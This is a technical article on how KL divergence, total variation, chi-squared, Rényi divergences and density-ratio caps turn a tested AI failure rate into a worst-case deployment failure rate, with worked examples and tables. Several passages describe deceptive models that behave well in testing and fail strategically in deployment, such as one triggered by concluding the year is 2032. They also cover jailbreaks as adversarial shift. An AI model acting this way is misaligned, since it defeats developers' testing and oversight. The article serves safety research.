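# Distribution-shift assumptions in KL divergence, total variation and other measures: what each guarantees about safety

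## Training and deployment distributions, and the measures of distance between them

In machine learning, distribution shift is any difference between the distribution on which developers trained or tested a system and the one it encounters in deployment. A distribution assigns probabilities to cases, such as the requests users send, or those requests together with the system's answers. Distribution shift is common. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays but did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the original hospital. He also doubts that broader training can remove the problem, because the world keeps changing and a deployed system may face a situation that was not possible when its training ended.

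A statistical guarantee about an AI system's safety usually covers only one distribution. Extending it to another requires an assumption about how far apart the two are, which can be measured in several ways. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Other measures can give very different values for the same shift, so the choice of measure affects how useful the guarantee is. P denotes the training (or trusted) distribution, Q the deployment distribution and A the set of failures, with p = P(A) and q = Q(A). All logarithms are natural.

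### What a failure rate in testing leaves open

Suppose an assistant fails on one request in a million in testing, so p = 10⁻⁶. A failure is any outcome the developers want the guarantee to exclude. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses a similar example, an engineering assistant that must never suggest an action leading to large-scale harm. At this rate, a billion requests produce about a thousand failures, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, considers models that receive billions of queries a day.

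Such a figure is hard to establish, because random testing needs millions of requests to detect a rate this low reliably. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, considers failures so rare that a billion trial runs might turn up none. Even if the figure is correct, it describes only P.

Knowing that p = 10⁻⁶ does not constrain q, which is 0 if deployment avoids the failing requests and 1 if it consists only of them. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves exactly as its developers want until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Test requests almost never lead it to that conclusion, so p is tiny, but ordinary requests do once 2032 arrives.

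Theorems about learning usually guarantee no more than a test does, and the simplest such theorem shows why. Suppose a learner keeps only rules that make no mistake on n independent examples from P. A rule whose true error rate exceeds ε is kept with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). So with enough examples, and not too many candidate rules, any rule the learner keeps very probably errs on at most an ε share of cases. This bounds the frequency of errors under P without identifying which cases they fall on.

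The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, writes in its research agenda that the guarantees it hopes to get from learning theory will usually take the form of a success rate of 1 − ε. Standard theory treats the failing cases as randomly distributed according to the underlying data, but the team writes that the worst case for safety is a sufficiently advanced model that "could strategically control the failures". Even a shift that isn't strategic does damage if it moves probability towards A.

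In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make two separate claims about an AI research agent that learns honesty through a game in which two AI debaters argue before a judge. The first is that good play in the game brings the agent's error rate down to some ε′. The second is that the rate will not exceed a larger ε during deployment, for which they rely on continued training on live cases rather than a measured distance between P and Q. They assume that each remaining error has the worst possible result, since they cannot tell where the errors will fall. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* puts the same kind of bound on the people whose judgement such a debate consults, who are taken to be wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions from a stated distribution, without anyone knowing which questions. Resolution, a nonprofit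 that researchers from the UK AISI team helped to found in 2026, says it aims to find principled reasons why alignment in situations developers control should generalise to situations they cannot easily control.

### Who moves the distribution

How much comfort a small distance between P and Q offers depends a good deal on what is doing the moving.

Sometimes the inputs change for reasons unconnected with the system's weaknesses. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measures such a case in systems that answer when they are confident enough and abstain otherwise. Its certificates hold only for the distribution that produced them. On CLINC, a benchmark of user requests, 6.25% of the evaluation pool falls outside the system's scope, compared with 18.18% of the official test mixture. When the out-of-scope share reaches 30%, the precision of an unadjusted system (the fraction of its answers that are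 right) drops to 0.753. Reweighting the data to match the new mix brings precision back up to 0.935, but the system then answers only 45.5% of requests.

A worse kind of natural shift changes which answers are right but leaves the requests the same, so comparing old and new inputs cannot reveal it. In the same experiments, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 at a shift severity of 5%, but only by roughly halving the share of requests answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system abstained on every request. A bound on the distance between P and Q covers this kind of shift only if P and Q are joint distributions over requests and outcomes.

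An adversary, by contrast, searches for A. Plaut counts jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get past a model's refusals, as this kind of distribution shift. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* warns that safety arguments about average behaviour give little assurance once an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. Even if a developer has searched for bad inputs, users may find ones it missed, since they may search with more resources.

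The model itself can also be the adversary. An attacker chooses Q to hit the model's existing failures, whereas a deceptive model predicts Q as well as it can and arranges to fail there. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that gradient descent has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to its developers, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the parameters of nature that way. The post concludes that one may learn about the world's inputs from samples but should not trust samples of the model's behaviour.

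Reinforcement learning also causes a distribution shift, because it changes a policy's behaviour to earn more reward. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action or a token given what has come before. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes the common pipeline, in which developers fit a reward model to a dataset until its expected error there is low, then optimise a policy against that reward model. The new policy may well produce cases that were rare in the dataset, and the reward model's error on those cases can be large even if its average error over the dataset is low. In practice, developers have access to both the old and new policies, so they can compute and limit the distance between them, which they cannot do for shifts in user traffic.

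### The measures, on one pair of distributions

Suppose the assistant's failure rate rises from 10⁻⁶ in testing to q = 10⁻³ in deployment, and we consider only whether each request leads to a failure. P and Q then have two outcomes each, so we can calculate every measure by hand.

KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of log(Q(x)/P(x)), measured in nats. KL(P‖Q) averages log(P(x)/Q(x)) under P and generally has a different value, so a bound of κ on "the KL divergence" is incomplete unless it gives the direction. Here "the KL bound" means KL(Q‖P) ≤ κ, with the deployment distribution first.

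Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. Hellinger distance H is also symmetric and is defined by H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)).

The remaining measures start from the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more likely an outcome is in deployment than in training. One can cap its maximum, a very strict assumption. Or one can take its variance under P, which is the chi-squared divergence χ². The Rényi divergences form a family with an order α:

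D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ Q(x)^α P(x)^(1−α).

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show how the family ties the others together. At order 1, as a limit, it is KL. At order 2 it is log(1 + χ²), at infinity it is the log of the largest density ratio, and at order ½ it is −2 log(1 − H²). The value never falls as the order rises. (Readers who look up their formulas should know that their squared Hellinger distance and their total variation are each twice the ones here.) None of these measures takes any account of how alike two outcomes are, which is the point of the Wasserstein distance.

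| Measure | Calculation for p = 10⁻⁶, q = 10⁻³ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance, H² | 1 − √(pq) − √((1−p)(1−q)) | 0.000469 |
| KL(P‖Q) | p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)) | 0.000993 |
| Total variation | q − p | 0.000999 |
| KL(Q‖P) | q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p)) | 0.00591 |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | log(1 + χ²) | 0.692 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (q−p)²/(p(1−p)) | 0.998 |
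| Rényi divergence, order infinity | log(q/p) | 6.91 |
| Maximum density ratio | q/p | 1,000 |

Failures have become a thousand times more common, but half the measures in the table are still close to zero. Total variation is about 0.001 because only a thousandth of the probability has moved. KL(Q‖P) is about six times larger, since it multiplies that thousandth by the log of the ratio, which is only 6.9. KL(P‖Q) lacks even that increase because it weights the failure term by p, one in a million, and nearly all of its value comes from the slight drop in successes.

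If deployment contains a kind of case that testing could never produce, so that p is exactly 0, then KL(Q‖P), chi-squared and the maximum ratio are all infinite, while KL(P‖Q) stays near 0.001. Any finite bound on KL(Q‖P), however large, therefore assumes that every kind of case that can occur in deployment had some chance of occurring in testing.

In the most extreme case, an attacker sends the assistant only requests that make it fail, in the same relative proportions as testing would have produced them. van Erven and Harremoës work out the general case, in which a distribution P is conditioned on an event A, and the Rényi divergence is −log P(A) at every order. Here P is the testing distribution and A is the set of failures, which gives a divergence of 13.8 nats. Total variation is 0.999999, just below its maximum of 1.

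### Grouping outcomes together

The two-outcome numbers are still meaningful for real requests, which have far more than two outcomes, because grouping outcomes together never increases any of these divergences. This is called the data-processing property. Sorting all requests into "fails" and "does not fail" can therefore hide a difference between P and Q, but cannot create one. van Erven and Harremoës prove the property for Rényi divergences of every order from 0 to infinity, which also covers KL, Hellinger, chi-squared and the maximum ratio. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) derives the simpler result that dividing the outcomes into finitely many groups cannot increase the divergence. For total variation, the property is immediate, since coarser groups leave fewer events on which P and Q could disagree.

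For KL, a short proof, which *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses to derive another inequality, splits the outcomes into failures and the rest. KL(Q‖P) then equals the two-outcome KL, plus q times the KL between Q and P within the failures, plus 1 − q times the KL between them within the rest. The last two terms cannot be negative, so the two-outcome KL is no larger than the full one.

The property also holds for random processing, provided the same process is applied to both distributions. If the assistant responds to a given request in the same way in testing and in deployment, a bound on the divergence between requests also bounds the divergence between its answers and between its failure rates. The bound on failure rates can fail if the right answers change while the requests stay the same.

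A divergence measured on coarse categories is a lower bound on the true divergence. In the CLINC data, when requests are sorted only into in-scope and out-of-scope, the rise in the out-of-scope share from 6.25% to 18.18% gives a KL(Q‖P) of about 0.083 nats. That is fourteen times the 0.0059 nats that would be enough, in principle, to make the assistant's failures a thousand times more common. Nothing suggests that the CLINC shift would do this, but a KL budget (the largest value an assumption allows) loose enough to admit an everyday change in traffic also admits shifts that would.

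### Why KL is the usual choice

KL is popular partly out of habit, despite how little it reacts in the table. Language models learn by minimising log loss, the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Averaged over the data, this loss equals the entropy of the data plus KL(data‖model). The entropy is fixed, so lowering the loss lowers this KL. UK AISI describes minimising this loss, also called cross-entropy, as still the dominant target when laboratories train on their large text corpora. But this KL compares the data with the model, so a low value is no evidence that the data resemble deployment.

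A better reason to use KL is that it is convenient for long outputs. KL adds up over steps, even when each step depends on the ones before. For two language models, the KL at each position is a finite sum, because both models supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Summing these values over positions and averaging over texts sampled from the first model estimates the total KL. This convenience has made KL the standard way to keep a model close to a base policy in reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models of the time as agents that a KL penalty keeps near a trusted base policy. Nobody has the probabilities for user traffic, so a KL bound there is an assumption or at best an estimate.

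A drawback of KL is that it is an average, so it gives little weight to rare events. The Alignment Research Center ran into this problem when it considered using KL to fit simplified models of a network's internal activity. A feature that tracks lethality might be informative about catastrophes but nearly useless for describing typical inputs, so learning it would do little to reduce KL. The Center wanted a measure more sensitive to the differences that affect catastrophe, but left defining one as an open problem.

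*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a concrete example of this complaint. A score follows an exponential distribution in the data, and deployment has N cases. The deployment distribution gives weight 2/N to a copy of the data distribution shifted up by log N + D, and the remaining weight to the original. The score that one case in N exceeds then rises by at least D, for any D, yet the KL divergence of deployment from the data is at most (3/N) log(1 + 2e^D), which vanishes as N grows. With a million cases and D = 5, the one-in-a-million score rises from 13.8 to at least 18.8 and the density ratio in that tail is almost 300, but the KL divergence is at most about 0.000017 nats.

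## Turning a divergence bound into a bound on failure probability

We can turn a limit on the distance between P and Q into a limit on q by sorting all outcomes into "failure" and "no failure". This gives two distributions, (p, 1 − p) for testing and (q, 1 − q) for deployment. By the data-processing property, they are no further apart than P and Q, so any limit on the distance between P and Q also applies to them. For a given p, this limit is an inequality in one unknown, q, however complicated the requests and answers are. The largest q that satisfies it is the guarantee.

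Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive a family of inequalities from this reduction, which they trace to earlier papers. In their version, a graded harm score between 0 and 1 can replace the yes-or-no failure event, and p and q are then the score's averages. The reduction also works for averages over several deployments. If a developer releases a system in ten countries, each with its own Q, a bound on the average KL divergence gives a bound on the average failure probability.

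### The worst case under a KL bound

Under the KL bound, the inequality to solve is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ κ.

The left side is zero at q = p and grows as q rises above p, so there is one largest solution. It has no closed form, but a computer can find it by bisection. For the assistant that fails once in a million test requests, with κ = 0.1 nats, the largest solution is q = 0.0119, or about one failure in 84 requests.

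Some Q reaches that figure, so the bound loses nothing by treating each outcome as only a failure or a success. We get this Q by multiplying the probability of every failing outcome by q/p and the probability of every other outcome by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so the full KL divergence equals the two-outcome one. In the example, each failing request becomes about 11,900 times as common and every other request becomes 1.2% rarer. Proving a better bound therefore requires knowing something besides p and κ, either about the shift or about which cases fail.

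The guarantee becomes empty once κ reaches ln(1/p), which is 13.8 nats here, because a divergence that large allows an attacker to send only failing requests. *Upper tails for arithmetic progressions revisited* (2024) uses the general fact that −ln P(A) is the smallest KL divergence from P of any distribution that makes the event A certain. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) likewise gives upper bounds on rare-event probabilities that are informative only while the KL divergence is below −ln p.

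### Formulas that avoid solving the equation

A rougher bound fits on one line. The terms q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) are never below −ln 2, and −(1 − q) ln(1 − p) is never negative. Dropping the latter and replacing the former by −ln 2 leaves κ ≥ q ln(1/p) − ln 2, so

q ≤ (κ + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

Gerchinovitz and colleagues call this the most classical bound. It is easy to remember and shows the role of ln(1/p) clearly, but it gives 0.057 in the example, nearly five times the exact answer. Even at κ = 0, when P and Q are identical and q must equal 10⁻⁶, it still gives 0.05, so it is of no use for small budgets.

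Other formulas give tighter bounds in some cases. *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015) replaces the additive ln 2 with a factor of 2. In nats, its bound is the larger of 2κ/(ln(1/p) + ln 2) and e√(2p). In the example this gives 0.0138, close to the exact 0.0119, but it can't go below 0.0038 however small κ is. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give q ≤ p + √(κ/ln(1/p)) for small p, from a sharpened form of Pinsker's inequality, the standard link between KL and total variation. At κ = 0.1 this gives 0.085, which is looser than the one-line bound, but it is tighter when κ is below about 0.039 nats.

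The most dependable of the group comes from *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025). For every t above 1,

q ≤ tp + κ/ln t,

and the user picks whichever t gives the smallest value. One way to prove it is to write ρ for q/p and note that the two-outcome KL is at least p(ρ ln ρ − ρ + 1). That function of ρ is convex, so it lies above its tangent line at t, and the tangent is at least (ρ − t) ln t. Hence κ ≥ (q − tp) ln t, which rearranges to the bound. In the example, the best t is about 1,800 and the bound is 0.015. With a budget of only 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, where the exact worst case is 10⁻⁵, this formula gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the sharpened Pinsker bound gives 10⁻³.

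There is little reason to use any of these in a safety case, since solving the equation takes a few lines of code. They are useful because they show how slowly the worst-case q falls as p falls.

### When the divergence runs the other way

Suppose the assumption is KL(P‖Q) ≤ κ, with the testing distribution first. The same reduction now gives

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ κ.

When p is tiny, the first term almost disappears because p multiplies it. The constraint is then roughly −ln(1 − q) ≤ κ, or q ≤ 1 − e^(−κ). At κ = 0.1 the worst q is 0.095, eight times as high as under the KL bound with the same κ. An assumption of "0.1 nats" that doesn't state the direction of the divergence therefore leaves the worst-case failure rate uncertain by a factor of eight.

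The gap between the two bounds widens as p shrinks. At p = 0, any finite bound on KL(Q‖P) rules out failures, but a bound of κ on KL(P‖Q) still allows a failure probability of up to 1 − e^(−κ).

Arguments from a low training loss use this direction of the divergence. Let P be the distribution of a trusted demonstrator's answers and Q that of a model trained to imitate the demonstrator. The model's excess log loss is then KL(P‖Q). Suppose it is 0.1 nats over a whole answer, which would be an excellent fit for a long text. In 9.5% of its answers, the model could still do something that the demonstrator does in only one answer in a million. Log loss penalises the model for giving too little probability to what the demonstrator does. It penalises extra bad behaviour only through the probability that behaviour takes from good answers, and here that penalty is small.

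### The same step for other measures

For total variation, the two-outcome distance is q − p when q is larger, so a limit of δ directly gives q ≤ p + δ. The worst Q moves δ of probability from the successes to A. When p is much smaller than δ, its exact value barely affects the bound.

For chi-squared, the two-outcome value is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), so a limit of c gives

q ≤ p + √(c p(1 − p)).

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives the same closed form for coverage instead of failure, with a parameter equal to c/2. The Q built by rescaling failures and successes separately also reaches this bound, since its density ratio takes only two values.

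The Rényi case needs a little more care. For an order α above 1, the two-outcome condition is

q^α p^(1−α) + (1 − q)^α (1 − p)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D).

Dropping the term for successes and solving for q leaves

q ≤ (p e^D)^((α−1)/α).

*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) proves this inequality from Hölder's inequality and uses it in reverse. It studies identical users of a noisy channel who must end up with different roles. The paper calculates how often they must collide in a simpler reference world, then uses the Rényi divergence to derive a lower bound on how often they collide in the real one.

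Dropping the success term loosens the bound. Even at D = 0, where the two distributions are the same, the formula at order 2 only guarantees q ≤ √p, which is 10⁻³ in the example, and no other budget gives a lower bound at that order. Certifying q ≤ 10⁻⁵ from p = 10⁻⁶ with this formula requires an order above 6. The full two-outcome condition has no such floor. At order 2 with D = 0.1, it gives a bound of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.05 × 10⁻³ from the formula, so it is worth solving the full condition when the budget is small.

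As the order goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 1 and e^D becomes the cap r on the density ratio, so q ≤ rp. This also follows directly from the cap, because if no outcome is more than r times as likely in deployment, no set of outcomes is either.

If the squared Hellinger distance is at most η and p is tiny, the largest possible q is about η(2 − η). Le Cam's inequality, which Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive by the same reduction, is easier to state in general but much looser when p is tiny. At η = 0.1, it gives a bound of 0.44, while the exact worst case is 0.19.

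Someone who knows more about the shift can use Rényi divergences of several orders at once. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) proposed these divergences for this kind of problem, where the true model is hard to work with and rare events determine the quantity of interest. Dupuis and colleagues then took the smallest bound over all orders. Suppose a request fails when a single score exceeds a threshold, the score follows a standard normal distribution in testing, and deployment raises its mean by 0.447 without changing its spread. The KL divergence is 0.1 nats and the Rényi divergence of order α is 0.1α. The formula is tightest near order 12, where it gives q ≤ 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, close to the true value of 8.3 × 10⁻⁶. The KL divergence alone gives a bound of only 0.012, because it cannot distinguish this shift from one of the same size concentrated entirely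 on the failures.

### The same number in different measures

The table gives the worst possible failure probability when each limit is 0.1, for p = 10⁻⁶ and for a system that is a million times safer in testing. The cap on the density ratio is e^0.1, or about 1.105, so that its logarithm is 0.1. All the values come from the exact two-outcome conditions.

| Measure limited to 0.1 | Worst q when p = 10⁻⁶ | Worst q when p = 10⁻¹² |
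|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.012 | 0.0047 |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chi-squared divergence | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Log of the maximum density ratio | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |

Equal numbers in different measures are not equally strong assumptions. Depending on the measure, "the shift is at most 0.1" can allow failures to become 11% more common or to affect one request in ten. The density ratio gives a strong guarantee because it requires a strong assumption, which will often be false, so the table does not show that it is the best measure to use. For example, a deployment in which one harmless kind of request becomes twice as common violates a density-ratio cap of 1.105.

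The last column shows how much better testing can help. Lowering p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² would take enormous effort. It would gain nothing under total variation, but it would lower the worst case by a factor of about 2.5 under the KL bound, a thousand under chi-squared, and a million under a density-ratio cap. A developer who can defend only a KL assumption should probably work on tightening κ rather than lowering p.

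In practice, p is an estimate. For small p, all of these bounds rise with p or stay nearly constant, so it is safe to use an upper confidence limit for p. For example, three million random test requests without a failure support p ≤ 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence.

### Working back from a target

Developers often set an acceptable failure rate first and then need to know how much shift it allows. Suppose the assistant's developers can accept q = 10⁻⁵, ten times the tested rate p. Substituting p and q into each two-outcome formula gives the largest divergence budget that guarantees a failure rate of at most q.

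| Measure | Largest budget that keeps q at or below 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL(P‖Q) | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ nats |
| Total variation | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL(Q‖P) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rényi divergence, order 10 | 1.0 |
| Maximum density ratio | 10 |

For most of the measures, these budgets seem too small to be realistic. The everyday change in traffic in the CLINC data was 0.083 nats, about six thousand times the KL budget in the table. For some deployments, someone might plausibly defend a density ratio bound of 10, or a Rényi divergence bound of 1.0 at order 10, which doesn't cap the density ratio but allows large ratios only with very small probability.

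One can also fix the limit on divergence and ask how safe the system must be in testing. Optimisation researchers have studied this for some time using chance constraints, which require that a bad event have at most a stated probability. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Hu and Hong proved in 2013 that requiring such a constraint to hold for every distribution within a KL limit is equivalent to requiring it for the original distribution alone, with a lower permitted probability. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier review, reports the corresponding result for the wider family of φ-divergences, which includes KL and chi-squared. The only extra work is computing the lower probability, as *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) notes.

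Cauchois and colleagues apply the idea to conformal prediction, a method that gives each input a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one with, say, 95% probability. That rate is guaranteed only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Cauchois and colleagues show that the worst case over all distributions within a divergence limit is again a two-outcome problem, and that the stricter coverage level needed in calibration depends on the divergence, its limit and the target, but not on P. For a KL limit of 0.1 and a target of 95%, the sets must cover about 99.7% of cases in calibration. This is tolerable because the sets only have to grow somewhat.

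A KL limit is workable for failure probabilities of a few per cent, but not for the much rarer failures that matter for catastrophic outcomes, unless κ is about the same size as the target rate. Guaranteeing q ≤ 0.001 under the same KL limit would require a tested failure rate p of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷, which no practical number of test requests could show. This figure follows from the approximation p ≈ q e^(−1−κ/q), in which p shrinks exponentially as κ/q grows. A chi-squared limit of 0.1 requires p of about 10⁻⁵, which takes some hundreds of thousands of clean tests, and a density-ratio cap of 1.105 requires only 9 × 10⁻⁴. With a total variation limit of 0.1, even p = 0 does not guarantee q ≤ 0.001.

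The results about stricter levels also depend on knowing the budget. Cauchois and colleagues prove that, with n calibration cases, coverage stays within order 1/n of the target if the true shift is no larger than the one they planned for. They call choosing the divergence and its limit "a longstanding problem" and describe their own method for estimating plausible shifts as still heuristic.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to planning routes for a robot or car among moving agents whose behaviour may differ from the training data. The planner avoids the regions where it predicts the other agents will be, and it enlarges those regions to allow for a limited shift. To keep the necessary enlargement small, the method observes something like traffic density during the drive and generates synthetic data to match, so the budget only has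 to cover the difference between the synthetic data and the real environment. Moving P closer to Q before applying the bound seems a sensible option when, as in the numbers above, a large budget would make the guarantee worthless.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) narrows the assumption in another way. Its proof applies the two-outcome step separately to each input, with a limit on how far that input's outcome distribution may move. The limit has to cover changes to which answers are right, but not changes to which requests arrive.

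### How much of a real shift goes into failures

In the worst-case Q, all of the allowed KL divergence comes from making failures more common. A real shift also changes which failures and which successes occur, and those changes add to the KL divergence without raising q. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) work with this division in actual language models to estimate how often a model still fails after safety training has made the failure too rare to count without a great many samples. One of their examples is code that compares two secret tokens with a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

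In general terms, their method shifts the model until failures are common, measures the rate there and extrapolates back. Let P be the outputs of the base model and Q those of the shifted one. They split the divergence by the chain rule, as in the short proof of the data-processing property:

KL(Q‖P) = d(q‖p) + q K_fail + (1 − q) K_rest.

Here d(q‖p) is the two-outcome KL divergence, and K_fail and K_rest are the divergences within the failures and within the other outputs. A developer with access to both models can estimate the left side from token probabilities, without checking whether any output failed.

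As the shift grows and q approaches 1, the last term vanishes and d(q‖p) approaches −ln p, so the total divergence levels off at −ln p + K_fail. If the kinds of failure stayed the same throughout, K_fail would be zero and the plateau would give the base failure rate without any labelled outputs. A plateau at 13.8 nats, for example, would mean one failure in a million. But K_fail is usually positive, which raises the plateau and makes failures look rarer than they are, so a safety guarantee based on it would be too optimistic. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore use the plateau only to decide where to use their labelled samples, and write that it "helps choose where to measure, but does not certify the extrapolation".

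Still, the two-outcome approximation fit the tested models well. Across six fine-tuned versions of one base model, tested with the same prompt for the same failure, the failure rate was close to a single function of KL divergence over roughly four powers of ten. That is much more regular than the worst-case bound would suggest. The reason may be that all six shifts were along directions created by fine-tuning the model to make this particular failure more or less likely. A shift in user traffic has no such connection to the failure, and nothing in the experiment suggests that its KL divergence would predict q.

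They tested the full method on 41 failure rates for which they also had independent direct counts. The estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts for 37 of them, including rates of a few in 100,000. Each estimate used a batch of 1,024 labelled outputs plus a larger unlabelled scan, whereas some of the direct counts took more than 100,000 outputs. The outputs were short code expressions in 29 cases and whole function bodies in the other 12. Function bodies can fail in more varied ways, but the typical error was a factor of about 1.4 for both.

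For one function body, the estimate was about an eighth of the true rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, so the method made the model look safer than it was. The method produced no estimate for one further pair of models, where its results would have been too high by factors of 11 and 71. But the researchers added the rule for withholding such estimates only after they had collected the reference counts for that pair. All of the evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

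The function bodies also show why K_fail matters. An alternative method estimates the failure rate under P by reweighting the failures seen under Q by their density ratios. It needs Q to produce the same kinds of failure as P. In one task, none of the failing programs in the reference sample appeared among the shifted model's failures, and the reweighted estimate was about 1% of the true rate, while the extrapolation was 31% too high.

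Estimating p to within a factor of three may be good enough for some of the bounds above but not for others. If the assistant's true p is 3 × 10⁻⁶ rather than 10⁻⁶, the worst-case failure probability under a KL limit of 0.1 rises only from 0.012 to 0.0135, but under a density-ratio cap it triples.

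## Converting between KL divergence and total variation

Safety arguments often combine results stated in different measures. For example, a developer might limit a model's KL divergence from a base model and then want to use a theorem that requires a limit on total variation. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a review of how such measures relate, notes that methods for bounding one can also yield bounds on another. A KL limit always implies a total variation limit, but the conversion loses most of what makes KL useful for rare failures. Converting a total variation limit into a KL limit requires extra assumptions, which rarely hold for text.

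### Pinsker's inequality

The standard conversion is

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

Total variation is symmetric, so KL here can be either KL(Q‖P) or KL(P‖Q).

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a proof from Yihong Wu's lecture notes that starts with two outcomes. Suppose q is larger than p, and write d(q‖p) for the two-outcome KL divergence, as before. The function q ln x + (1 − q) ln(1 − x) has derivative (q − x)/(x(1 − x)), and d(q‖p) is its value at x = q minus its value at x = p. Since x(1 − x) is never more than ¼,

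d(q‖p) = ∫ₚ^q (q − x)/(x(1 − x)) dx ≥ 4 ∫ₚ^q (q − x) dx = 2(q − p)².

With more than two outcomes, the same bound follows from considering the event whose probability differs most between P and Q. That difference is the total variation, and by the data-processing property the two-outcome KL for that event is at most the full KL, so 2TV² ≤ KL.

The only loss in the two-outcome step comes from replacing x(1 − x) by ¼, and it is almost zero when p and q are both close to ½. For example, the total variation between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1. The KL divergence of the fair coin from the other is 0.0204 nats, so Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.101 on the total variation. As the bias shrinks, the ratio of KL to TV² approaches 2, so the constant ½ in TV² ≤ ½ KL can't be made smaller. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) credits this sharp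 constant to Csiszár, Kullback and Kemperman. Combining two of Pinsker's own bounds gives only TV ≤ √(102 KL).

### Large divergences and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound

At 2 nats Pinsker's bound reaches 1, which is true of any two distributions. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound always stays below 1:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

The proof uses two sums over all outcomes. The sum of the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) is 1 − TV, and the sum of the larger is 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these sums is at least (Σ √(P(x)Q(x)))². By Jensen's inequality, this square is at least e^(−KL), so 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL).

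Neither bound is the best possible. Koolen (2020), *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, shows how to find the largest total variation at a given KL by minimising a convex function of one variable, which is easy to do numerically. The last column of the table comes from this calculation.

| KL divergence | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Largest TV possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.224 | 0.308 | 0.222 |
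| 1 nat | 0.707 | 0.795 | 0.664 |
| 2 nats | 1 (no information) | 0.930 | 0.865 |
| 5 nats | no information | 0.997 | 0.993 |

The two bounds cross near 1.59 nats. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses this threshold to choose between them. Some of its terms measure how much a trained model reveals about a coin flip that decided which of two examples went into the training set. One flip can contribute at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so Pinsker is tighter. Three flips together can reach 2.08 nats, so the other bound may be tighter.

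Canonne shows that the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is never more than a factor of √2 worse than Pinsker's, and mentions a bound by Vajda that is even tighter but awkward to use. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove another version, TV ≤ 1 − 0.692 e^(−KL). At 2 nats it gives 0.906, which is tighter than the 0.930 from Bretagnolle–Huber, but it never falls below 0.308, even when P and Q are identical.

A total variation of 0.997 gives no useful limit on failures. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is more helpful for showing how much data it takes to tell two distributions apart. Canonne's main example is distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of error. Pinsker's inequality gives a minimum of about 10,000 tosses, which would hardly change if we demanded far greater certainty. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound gives a minimum of 62,000, which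 keeps rising as the permitted error falls.

### What early conversion costs

For the assistant that fails once in a million test requests, with KL(Q‖P) at most 0.1 nats, converting the KL limit to total variation with Pinsker's inequality gives q ≤ 0.22. Applying the KL limit directly to the failure set gave q ≤ 0.012, which is about 19 times lower.

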